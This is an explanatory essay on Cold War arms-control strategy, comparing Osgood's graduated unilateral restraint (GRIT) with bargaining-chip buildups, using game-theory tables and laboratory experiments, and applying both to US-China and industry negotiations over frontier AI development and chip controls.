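# Unilateral Arms Restraint and Bargaining-Chip Buildups as Models for AI Negotiations

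## Why rivals who would both gain from restraint keep arming

Unilateral restraint and bargaining-chip buildups are two opposed ways of bringing a rival to an arms agreement. In unilateral restraint, a government takes a limited step on its own, such as halting weapons tests, and invites the rival to match it. In a bargaining-chip buildup, a government builds weapons or protects a lead, and offers to trade them away in negotiations. American and Soviet leaders tried both during the Cold War. In 2026, AI companies and American and Chinese officials face a similar choice over the most capable AI models.

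Both methods are answers to the same puzzle. Two rivals can each prefer a world with fewer weapons, and still go on arming.

### The security dilemma

Much of the explanation is the security dilemma. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Between the world wars, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." He may well have meant it, but his assurance did not reduce the damage the navy could do.

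No higher authority enforces states' promises, and leaders cannot bind their successors. So a government has to judge its rival by what the rival could do as well as by what it says, and it may mistake a fearful rival for an aggressive one, or the reverse. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors, and that any nation which felt threatened should remember that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was proof of Soviet aggression. British governments in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. They thought Hitler had limited grievances and tried to satisfy him. That policy might have suited an insecure Germany, but in Jervis's judgement it helped destroy Europe.

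### Two games with different remedies

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, separates two situations that look alike from outside. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to hold back or arm, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better. Here is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
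| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A arms | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by arming and 10 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both arm and get 1 each, although they would get 10 each if both held back.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the following payoffs for a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task:

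| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A arms | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only difference between the tables is that arming alone now brings 2 instead of 12, which is less than shared restraint brings. A now does best by holding back if B holds back, but still does best by arming if B arms. Shared restraint and mutual arming are therefore both stable, and which one the rivals reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

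Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to A, and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, which means when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, arming is worth 12*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 11*p*. That is more than 10*p* at every value of *p*, so A would arm even if it were certain that B would hold back.

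This is why a first step can work in one game and fail in the other. In the stag hunt, if A stops testing a weapon and B takes this as a sign that A will keep holding back, B's estimate of *p* rises. Once it passes the threshold, it is in B's interest to hold back too, even though B's payoffs haven't changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same step only shows B that it can get 12 by continuing to arm.

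Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need a further reason to hold back, and repeated play may give them one. Suppose each side holds back until the other arms, and then arms for good. A side that cheats gains 2 today (12 instead of 10) and loses 9 in every later round (1 instead of 10). With these payoffs, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below two elevenths, or about 18%. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) treats such strategies of reciprocity as a direct path to cooperation in repeated games, and stresses the ability to tell a rival's cooperation from its defection. A penalty can also support restraint. If a side that armed while the other held back faced a penalty of 3, its payoff would fall from 12 to 9 and the game would become a stag hunt.

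It would still be a hard stag hunt, though, because with 9 in place of 2, A has to think B more likely than not to hold back. The score for holding back alone matters even more. If holding back alone meant conquest, and so scored −100 instead of 0 in Katzke and Futerman's original table, A would have to be about 93% sure of B before holding back, even though both countries would still like shared restraint best. Jervis thought that this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A country that could not survive being cheated has no time to wait and see what its rival does, as a more secure country would, so it will arm at the first ambiguous sign.

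*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of why states fail to cooperate, and that scholars should instead model how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. Both games also assume that each side prefers shared restraint to a shared race. A government that expects to win the race may prefer to race. Reassurance will do little to change the behavior of such a rival, and much of the argument for building leverage is about rivals of this kind.

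### Initiatives, moratoria, disarmament and treaties

Restraint can take several legal and practical forms, and people often confuse them. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) define unilateral initiatives as measures that a state or group of states takes to reduce or eliminate weapons without necessarily demanding anything in return. In practice, most are limited, and most come with an invitation to match them.

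A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, which the declaring state can end at will. In July 1985, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took a unilateral initiative by declaring a moratorium on nuclear tests from 6 August until 1 January, to be extended if the United States stopped testing too. Unilateral disarmament goes further, because the state gives up a capability whatever its rival does. The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 is a borderline case. Bidgood and Revill count it as an initiative, but the United States gave up a whole class of weapon without making this conditional on Soviet action. A negotiated treaty binds both sides to an agreed text, often with agreed means of checking compliance.

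Unilateral initiatives are quicker than treaties, and they let two countries with very different forces each choose a step that suits its own. But Bidgood and Revill note that the initiating state gets no promise of a response, and the rival may dismiss the gesture as propaganda. The two sides usually have no agreement on inspections, so the rival has to rely on its own satellites and sensors, or on whatever the initiating state chooses to show. The initiating state can also drop the policy as quickly as it adopted it.

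Verification, or checking that the other party is keeping its promises, helps with some of this. Katzke and Futerman point out that in a stag hunt it makes cheating visible without changing the payoffs. Visible cheating would lead both sides to arm, so neither has a reason to cheat. According to Jervis, inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of trouble, but even a perfect system cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones has a similar effect, because each side can see how the other behaved last time and stands to lose little if the other cheats next time.

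Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous for everyone that rivals would need little trust in each other to hold back. That conclusion depends on scoring a shared race (1) almost as low as losing one (0). A government that thinks it could survive a race but not a defeat is closer to the 93% case and will want much stronger proof.

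Inspection can also endanger the country being inspected. Katzke and Futerman borrow from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman the idea that monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that it creates this danger. On this account, many possible treaties fail because no arrangement meets both conditions.

### Two positions on who should go first

People who favour moving first think that the rival is arming largely out of fear, so the situation is, or can become, a stag hunt. In their view, more weapons would only confirm the rival's fears, but a step of restraint that an aggressor would be unwilling to take is good evidence about intentions. The psychologist Charles Osgood turned this idea into a plan for a series of small, announced steps. Jervis's work partly supports this view. He argued that unless a state can make mutual arming the worst outcome for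 its rival, pressure will probably fail in the short run and, in the long run, may convince the rival that it faces an aggressor.

People who favour building leverage think that a rival signs when it would be worse off without a deal, and that a government which gives something up for nothing has less to offer later. They would build or keep a weapon partly as a bargaining chip, to be traded away in a deal. Often they are also making a judgement about the rival itself. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes a school which holds that some states are more prone to war than others, so good agreements keep the peaceful powers ahead. The case for leverage also fits the game that theorists call chicken, in which a shared race is so ruinous that each side would rather be outarmed. The side that convincingly refuses to back down gets its way, unless the other side refuses too.

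### What is under negotiation in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and several developers in China. They train a model by running enormous quantities of data through specialised chips in large data centres. The computing power needed to train a model and then run it for users is called compute.

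Compute is about the closest thing in AI to a missile that inspectors can count. Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence project would need data-centre construction large enough for satellites to observe easily. They add that checking gets harder if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to train with far less compute.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) reported a further acceleration since the summer of 2026. He attributed this mainly to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models, which then do the same.

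Three things are on the table:

- The speed of development. Amodei calls his proposal pacing: companies would go on training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.
- Safety checks, such as giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can see how a company trains its models and whether it keeps its commitments.
- Access to chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) favours seeking coordination with Beijing on safety while keeping those controls.

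Companies are negotiating with one another and with their own governments over the pace of AI work and the checks on it. Talks between states have barely begun. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

Nobody has settled which game the United States and China are playing. Katzke and Futerman say it is a stag hunt, because a race could bring war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that both governments are racing. It finds that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and it warns against provoking Beijing into one.

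In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends partly on how bad the states think losing control of the AI would be. If both think it would be bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they think it would be less bad, they may be in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if it expects the other to, or in a race that neither can leave without ending up worse off. A race is most likely when the two states are nearly level, which is a problem for advocates of restraint because the real gaps are small. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

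The model has one more outcome, which neither payoff table contains because both treat the two sides as equals. In this outcome, the leader has a good chance of winning and strongly fears catastrophe, so it pauses. The follower is less afraid, sees a chance to overtake, and races.

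## The case for moving first: Osgood's plan of small, announced steps

A country that pauses while a less fearful rival races ahead could lose what it was trying to protect. The American psychologist Charles Osgood wanted a government to be able to move first without taking that risk. He published an early article, *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism*, in 1959, and the plan had its formal name by the time of *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960). His fullest statement was the 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, in which he called the policy "an arms race in reverse" (quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, 1987).

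In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), Osgood recalled doodling at a conference in the early 1960s and noticing that the initials of "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction" spelled GRIT. He generally disliked acronyms, but this one was easy to remember and suggested the determination and patience the plan would need.

### An arms race run backwards

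In an arms race, one side builds weapons without negotiating, the other feels it must respond, and the steps get bigger. Osgood argued that the same process could work in reverse. A government would take a small step that lowered tension without endangering its own security, and try to draw a similar step from its rival. If the rival responded in kind, both could risk a little more next time.

Osgood presented the idea to a meeting of Tocsin, a Harvard student group, in October 1961. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he thought disarmament talks looked futile while each side's moves kept confirming the other's fears. But he took hope from how quickly the two powers copied each other, because they might copy peaceful moves too. He said two moves earlier that year had markedly changed how each country's press portrayed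 the other: a Soviet gesture over a captured American RB-47 aircraft, and President Kennedy's renewed assurance that U-2 spy flights had stopped.

Osgood intended initiatives to give negotiations the momentum they lacked, not to replace treaties. He described the process as "more like courtship than marriage".

### Why one gesture is not enough

Osgood's plan depends on a claim about how people think about enemies. The mind prefers ideas that fit together, a tendency he called "psycho-logic". People say sentences like "Tom is tall and strong" faster than "Tom is tall but weak". In the same way, people who see their own side as good and kind find it easiest to believe that their opponents are bad and cruel. They then judge the same act differently depending on who does it. Sending troops to a friendly country on the other side's border seems acceptable when our side does it and outrageous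 when the enemy does.

An enemy image of this kind can survive much contrary evidence. Osgood recalled that many Americans in the 1960s could not believe the Soviet Union and China had fallen out, and suspected a communist trick. A rival is likely to distrust a single peaceful gesture in the same way, and can dismiss it as propaganda or take it as a sign of weakness. Osgood thought fear makes this worse, because people under heavy stress fall back on their most habitual ideas just when they need new ones.

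A long, consistent series of steps is harder to explain away, as an invented example shows. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A sincerely wants to reduce tension. B also thinks a sincere A would have a 90% chance of carrying out any given step, and a deceitful A a 60% chance. After one completed step, B should raise its estimate of A's sincerity from 10% to about 14%, which is hardly enough to change a policy. The estimate reaches 46% after five steps and exceeds 85% after ten.

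The calculation also shows how the plan can fail. If B thinks a deceitful A would be just as likely as a sincere one to take these steps, the estimate stays at 10% however many A takes. So at least some steps have to be ones a deceiver would rather avoid, which theorists call costly signals. The steps also have to be separate pieces of evidence, because B would learn little more from ten versions of the same easy gesture than from the first.

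### The ten rules

Osgood revised his rules over the years. His 1983 version has ten:

1. Keep enough nuclear weapons to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation for a nuclear attack. Osgood wanted governments to keep only the minimum that would deter an attack, and to make clear that its purpose was retaliation. He regarded this deterrent as a secure base from which to take limited risks.
2. Keep enough conventional forces to meet conventional aggression with a response on a matching scale. The two sides should stay roughly equal where their forces face each other, and withdrawals should begin in the calmest regions.
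3. Match the risk of each step to the rival's response so far. If the rival answers in good faith, the next step can be larger. If it does not, the next step should carry about the same risk as the last.
4. Vary the type of step and the place. This avoids weakening any one part of the country's defences. It also avoids pressing the rival repeatedly on one point, which would leave it fewer ways to respond.
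5. Show a sincere intention to reduce tension, and signal a complete change of policy at the start. Do not mix conciliation with threats.
6. Announce each step in advance, as part of a deliberate policy. A large and sudden first move could look like a loss of nerve and encourage aggression.
7. Invite the rival to respond in some form, without saying exactly how. An exact request sounds like a demand, and a demand implies punishment if the rival refuses.
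8. Carry out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
9. Keep going for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at all. Osgood compared this to steadily pounding a nail, and admitted that it alarmed most military men.
10. Make each step as clear and as easy to verify as possible. Early steps carry little risk, so they are a good place to start wearing down a rival's resistance to inspection.

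The seventh rule reflects Osgood's belief that a rival's attitude softens most when the rival voluntarily makes a conciliatory move. A reply given under pressure would not have that effect.

Two of the six rules that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes from the 1962 book add further conditions. The rival should not be able to predict a step's subject, place or timing before it is announced, and the steps should continue even when events elsewhere are raising tension. Together with the second rule, the latter condition gives Osgood's answer to encroachment. If the rival seizes territory, the government resists there, on a matching scale, and carries on with its announced steps elsewhere.

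Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation specialist who argued in 2021 for reviving GRIT, notes that Osgood had expanded his criteria to ten by 1980, with much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first if the other side defects. That protection matters a great deal in the previous section's stag hunt, where holding back alone meant conquest and scored −100. A had to be about 93% sure that B would hold back before doing so itself. Dividing the bargain into a hundred equal parts would not by itself lower that figure, because the possible gain from each part would shrink along with the possible loss. But if A keeps a deterrent that rules out conquest, so that being exploited scores −1 and the other scores stay the same, A needs to be only 20% sure. Small steps still let A see how B behaves before it risks more.

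Osgood's plan, known as GRIT, requires a country to keep enough strength to stay safe however its rival behaves. Nuclear weapons can provide that security, because a country with enough survivable missiles can deter an attack even if its rival has more. Anyone who wants to apply GRIT to AI has to find another source of security.

Osgood's fifth rule conflicts with the idea of building weapons as bargaining chips. He argued that threats and promises provoke incompatible reactions, so a government that uses both destroys the credibility of each. A new missile programme intended as leverage would undo the effect of the initiatives around it. This position is somewhat strained, since a nuclear deterrent is itself a threat. He needed to distinguish a standing ability to answer an attack from new moves that suggest an intention to launch one.

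### Five steps, with and without an answer

A hypothetical case shows how the rules work together. Countries A and B each have 1,000 long-range nuclear missiles, and A's planners think 400 would be enough to deter an attack. A announces a policy of reducing tension, gives two months' notice of each step, and invites B to respond however it likes. The first two steps resemble suggestions Osgood made at Harvard. He proposed that the United States set up a two-way early-warning system, to show that it did not intend to strike first, and withdraw from some foreign bases.

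| Step | If B answers | If B exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gives B live data from its early-warning radars. B stops jamming A's radio broadcasts. | A gives B the data. B uses it, but dismisses the offer as propaganda. |
| 2 | A closes a small base in a quiet region. B brings home a bomber squadron from another quiet region. | A closes the base. B lands troops on a disputed island, and A's forces drive them off. |
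| 3 | A scraps 20 missiles in view of B's satellites. B scraps 15 old bombers. | A lifts a ban on selling farm machinery to B. B buys some and offers nothing. |
| 4 | A withdraws 5,000 troops from a tense border. B withdraws 4,000 and lets A's observers watch. | A opens its universities to B's students. B sends a few and offers nothing. |
| 5 | A scraps 100 missiles and B scraps 90, with inspectors from each side present. | A scraps 5 missiles. B builds 30. |

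If B answers, A ends with 880 missiles and B with 910, and inspectors have entered both countries for the first time. B's replies often differ in kind from A's steps and are a little smaller, but they show the same intention, which is all Osgood asked for. A moves from scrapping 20 missiles to scrapping 100 only after B has replied four times.

If B exploits A's restraint, A ends with 995 missiles against B's 1,030 and loses one small base. A is worse off, but still has far more than the 400 missiles it needs. It also has evidence that B is not arming only out of fear, because fear alone would have given B little reason to land troops on the island.

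In that second case, the harder question is when A should stop. Osgood said the steps should continue for a considerable period, but he gave no date or number of failures after which a government should conclude that its rival is ambitious rather than frightened. A's leaders would also have to defend selling farm machinery to a country their soldiers had just been fighting.

### How the plan differs from tit-for-tat

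GRIT is easy to confuse with tit-for-tat, a much better known strategy for repeated games. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy won a tournament of more than sixty computer programs organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, according to the foreword to his *A Passion for Cooperation* (2023). The programs played a prisoner's dilemma over a couple of hundred rounds. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 points and the other got none.

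Tit-for-tat rewards cooperation and punishes defection immediately, but it has no way to restore cooperation after it breaks down. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, the other copies the defection while the first copies the earlier cooperation. They then keep taking turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If both defect in the same round, each copies the other's defection from then on and gets 1 point a round. Two governments that each promise to stop arming as soon as the other does are stuck in the same way.

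A player following Osgood's plan would break the run of mutual defection by cooperating first. Against a tit-for-tat player, the initiator loses 1 point, because it gets nothing for one round instead of 1. The other player then copies the cooperation and both get 3 points a round, so the initiator recovers its loss in the next round. If a more suspicious rival ignores four gestures before it reciprocates, the initiator loses 4 points and needs two rounds of mutual cooperation to win them back. If the rival never reciprocates, the initiator loses a point each time it cooperates, which is why Osgood wanted unanswered steps to stay small.

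After that first move, the two strategies have more in common. Under both, a player responds to cooperation with cooperation and retaliates when attacked. The main difference is that when the other side does not respond, a tit-for-tat player stops cooperating, while an Osgood player takes another small step on schedule.

### Laboratory tests

Psychologists began testing the idea in the 1960s. In 1968, Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published an experiment that presented the prisoner's dilemma as an arms race and let players choose how much to cooperate, not just whether to. Pilisuk describes the design in Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation*. The experimenters gave some players false reports of their opponent's moves, so these players were really facing a set strategy. For one group, the strategy was to make small conciliatory moves and honestly announce them beforehand. For another,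 it was tit-for-tat. A third group consisted of real pairs who played without interference. The announced conciliatory moves produced more cooperation than either alternative. Pilisuk calls this a partial test of Osgood's hypothesis.

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, and his colleagues then tested individual parts of the plan. Their subjects also played against a simulated opponent.

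Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. For the first 10 of 30 rounds, a simulated player cooperated half the time. For the next 10, it either followed GRIT, played tit-for-tat or cooperated every time. Both types of people responded cooperatively only to GRIT. The failure of constant cooperation suggests that kindness alone did not persuade people to cooperate, which fits Osgood's insistence that his plan was different from giving up one's defences.

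The wording of an announcement also mattered. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, Lindskold and Finch (1981) had 48 people play 30 rounds against a simulated player. After the tenth round, some received a handwritten note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others got a note saying that the sender would cooperate because that was how both could get the most points, and the rest got no note. The unconditional note drew more cooperation than the conditional one, especially in the last 10 rounds, when the simulated player always cooperated and was easiest to exploit. This supports Osgood's seventh and eighth rules. But the conditional note worked better than no note, so the experiment also gives some support to offering a trade.

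In most real conflicts, the side that moves first is exposed while the other decides what to do. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, recreated this with 96 people, half of them women, who chose before a simulated player, after it or at the same time. In the first of three blocks of rounds, the simulated player cooperated half the time. In the second, it either continued to do so or announced and followed a conciliatory strategy (GRIT), with some retaliation when the subject exploited it. In the third, it always cooperated. GRIT produced more cooperation than the 50% strategy in all three orders of play, including when subjects could see the simulated player's move and take advantage of it. The difference lasted through the third block, after the retaliation had stopped.

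This design leaves open which part of the strategy was responsible, because the GRIT player in the second block differed from the control player in both its announcements and its behavior.

*Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) also offers some evidence on firmness. In the experiment, 60 women could threaten a simulated opponent with a 10-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When a subject imposed the penalty, the opponent responded with a penalty of 0, 5, 10 or 20 points. Later it sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. At first, the promises drew more cooperation from subjects who had received an equal 10-point penalty than from those who had received 5 or 20. Equal retaliation is close to Osgood's second rule, under which a country responds to aggression on the same scale.

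### From the laboratory to governments

One objection is that people playing for points in a university laboratory tell us little about states. A player who trusts the wrong opponent loses a few points, while a government that does so could lose a war. The players also have no generals, allies or voters to answer to.

The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz raised several of these problems in the mid-1960s, although he thought the idea was stronger than its opponents believed. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, he argued that its supporters assumed the United States and the Soviet Union were growing more alike, and that Moscow would therefore be willing to follow an American lead. He thought the Cold War was a clash of national interests that a change of attitude would not remove. He doubted that officials under stress would respond rationally to a rational policy. He also expected initiatives to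 create new fears at home, for example among workers whose jobs depended on military production.

Osgood contributed to *The Liberal Papers*, a 1962 collection of essays on foreign policy that the Republican Senate leader Everett Dirksen mocked as "The Run-Out Papers". *Time*'s *Throwing the Book* complained that nearly all the essays treated the Cold War as a result of American hostility towards Russia and China, rather than the other way around. If Dirksen and *Time* were right about who was hostile, Osgood's small steps would mostly have met with the responses in the second column of the table.

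Defenders of the plan can reply, in part, that the experiments are a useful test of Osgood's psychology. They show that people who have come to distrust an opponent often respond to announced, unconditional and firm conciliation, even when they could safely exploit it. Lindskold deliberately included the exposed position that a government moving first would normally be in. Playing for a few points cannot reproduce the fear of conquest, though, so evidence about its effects has to come from history.

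Osgood agreed that most tests of GRIT had taken place in laboratories. Outside the laboratory, he could point to a few isolated episodes, such as the step-by-step withdrawal of American and Soviet tanks facing each other at close range in Berlin in the early 1960s. He could also point to one longer trial, which began with Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963. He argued that doing nothing was also unsafe, because a tense standoff was dangerous in the long run, and that escalation against a nuclear power carried the greatest risk. With GRIT, he argued, "the risk comes in small packages".

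The idea never quite disappeared. Osgood sat on an advisory board of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1964 to 1971. In a 2021 article, Bidgood argued that Kennedy, and George H. W. Bush in his 1991 nuclear initiatives, used the approach to weaken each side's image of the other as an enemy, and that it could bring the United States and Russia back to nuclear talks. She expected the pandemic to force cuts in military budgets, which would make self-restraint easier. She also thought that separate, reciprocal steps might work better than the usual two-power treaty when countries have very different arsenals or when more than two are negotiating. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Pilisuk suggested small opening moves in that conflict, including safe passage for civilians and a gradual easing of sanctions.

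Bidgood also reports a serious objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, that GRIT does not guarantee that a rival who cooperates when the stakes are low will do so when they are higher. Each round of successful steps raises the stakes and the temptation to cheat. In the invented case, a deceitful B could answer the first four steps, wait for A to scrap 100 missiles, and then keep its own. A would still have 880, so B would gain little. The danger would be much greater if the early replies had persuaded A to go below 400.

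## The case for building leverage first: bargaining chips

Under Osgood's plan, a government takes each step without requiring anything in return. Officials who prefer to build leverage think this wastes it, and that only leverage could make an ambitious rival negotiate.

Leverage is the ability to make a rival worse off without a deal than with one. A bargaining chip is meant to provide leverage, and it does not have to be a weapon. American controls on exports of AI chips to China could be one.

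### Why a rival that is ahead has little reason to sign

David Cooper, a former director of strategic arms control policy at the Pentagon, sets out this view in full in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence think tank. He argues that each Cold War superpower preferred superiority to a balance, and would agree to equal limits only once it was convinced that it could not win an advantage and keep it.

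On this view, a rival that is ahead loses something by signing, and a rival that is catching up would be promising to stay behind. Cooper thinks Russia is now ahead and China is catching up. He cites 2024 estimates of 4,380 nuclear weapons for Russia, 3,708 for the United States and more than 500 for China, whose total had grown by 40% in five years. The spokesman for China's embassy in Washington similarly said in 2023 that China's forces were far from matching those of the other two, so it was too early to join their talks.

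If that is how rivals think, a one-sided concession makes a deal less likely. Cooper's example is a plan from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, for tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind that armies might use on a battlefield. The United States would promise not to develop new ones, then bring home those it keeps in Europe, and then negotiate a treaty with Russia. Cooper says this order is backwards. Russia has at least ten times as many of these weapons, and the United States could offer the first two steps in return for Russian cuts. Once it had taken those steps, Russia would have no reason to cut.

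President Nixon and his Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, used the same argument against withdrawing American troops from Europe. *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* (Hayes, 1974) reports that they said a unilateral withdrawal would remove the Soviet bloc's incentive to negotiate a mutual one. Nixon's Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger, called weapons programmes "the coin of this particular realm". A State Department paper of January 1970 applied the idea to missile defence, warning that if Congress refused to expand the American system, the Soviet incentive to negotiate limits might fall "almost to the vanishing point".

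Ronald Reagan explained the theory in a televised address in November 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982). He said the Soviet Union was so far ahead that it had little incentive to negotiate unless the United States showed the will to rebuild. Without new weapons, he argued, American negotiators would have "nothing to bargain with except talk". He added that the United States had repeatedly cut its own forces in the hope that the Soviets would follow, but that they had always kept building.

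Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's Defense Secretary, had made a similar complaint in 1979: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Cooper notes that hawks often quote this line against restraint. But it also complicates the case for bargaining chips. A rival that builds regardless will ignore Osgood's small steps, but it will also match a new weapon, which may cancel the leverage.

### The freeze that each side wanted when it was ahead

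Cooper's neatest historical example is a proposal to freeze both nuclear arsenals at their existing size. Between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, the superpowers exchanged positions on it:

| | Late 1960s | Early 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead in nuclear forces | United States | Soviet Union |
| Seemed ahead, or likely to pull ahead, in missile defence | Soviet Union | United States |
| Wanted a freeze | United States | Soviet Union |
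| Wanted cuts to equal levels, with no new limits on missile defence | Soviet Union | United States |

In 1967, President Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their nuclear forces and give up missile defences. The Soviet Union was steadily catching up in missiles, so a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent. The Soviets would also have lost their apparent lead in defences. They refused, and suggested that both sides cut to equal, lower levels and leave missile defences unrestricted. Johnson's officials thought this was a ploy. The United States would have had to make the larger cuts, and Soviet defences would have worked better against the smaller American force that remained.

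By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had the larger arsenal. Reagan was building up American forces, and in 1983 he launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile defence research programme. A popular movement in the United States was calling for a freeze, which Moscow supported. Reagan's officials said a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage that they were working to remove. They wanted equal cuts without further limits on missile defence, much as Moscow had in 1967.

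Cooper admits that this account leaves out a good deal, including domestic politics and the balance of conventional forces. The episode is convincing evidence that governments judge a proposal by who is ahead, but much weaker evidence that building weapons produces agreements, because the other side refused in both periods. It also does not show that the side behind was ambitious, since a government that was merely frightened would also object to permanent inferiority.

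### What a new weapon can do to a bargain

A simple model shows how a chip is supposed to work. Suppose A and B can share 100 points if they reach an agreement. Neither will accept less than its no-deal payoff, which is what it would get if talks failed. After each receives that amount, they split the rest equally.

If A's no-deal payoff is *a* and B's is *b*, A gets *a* + (100 − *a* − *b*)/2, which simplifies to 50 + (*a* − *b*)/2. A's share therefore depends on the gap between the two no-deal payoffs, and A can increase it by raising its own no-deal payoff or lowering B's.

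| | A's no-deal payoff | B's no-deal payoff | Left to divide | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| A builds a weapon | 35 | 35 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| B builds one in reply | 25 | 45 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

A's weapon raises its share from 40 to 50, even if A never uses it and scraps it as part of the deal. If A had instead given up an existing weapon for nothing, and this had changed the no-deal payoffs to 20 and 60, A would have got only 30. This example shows why advocates of leverage think restraint gives away what a rival would otherwise have to make concessions to get.

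In the last row, B's reply returns the shares to where they started, but both sides are worse off because they have built weapons. If each weapon uses up 4 points, A ends with 36 and B with 56. A would gain 6 points by building if B did not reply and lose 4 if it did, so building is worthwhile for A only if the chance of a reply is below 60%.

B has good reason to respond by building its own weapon, because it gets 56 points if it builds and 50 if it does not. It would accept the weaker position only if its weapon cost more than 10 points or if it lacked the technology to build one. The case for leverage is therefore strongest against a rival that would struggle to keep up.

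Some American officials have said openly that this is the plan. Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy in 2020, said the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". Woolf (2020) replies in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* that voters might not support all the spending a large economy could sustain. American commanders might also prefer to spend extra money on something other than nuclear weapons. A weaker rival also has choices besides signing an agreement. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded some of its forces while agreeing to limit others.

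A chip can also make a deal possible where none existed. Suppose B thinks it would get 75 by racing, while A would still get 30. Those add up to 105, so no division of 100 satisfies both. If A's new weapon convinces B that racing would bring it only 50, some divisions would satisfy both. This use matters most to Cooper, who wants Russia and China to conclude that an arms race would end in stalemate. The same reasoning applies to a rival that is behind but rising, which will compare a deal today with the better terms it expects later.

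The model leaves out the risk that a race ends in war before anyone signs a deal. It also treats the no-deal payoffs as known, when in practice B has to guess what A will do with its weapon.

### A threat that A must be willing to give up

A bargaining chip works only if B fears the weapon, believes that A will deploy it if talks fail, and believes that A will trade it away if they succeed. The last two conditions conflict because most of what A does to show that it will deploy the weapon also suggests that it will never give the weapon up.

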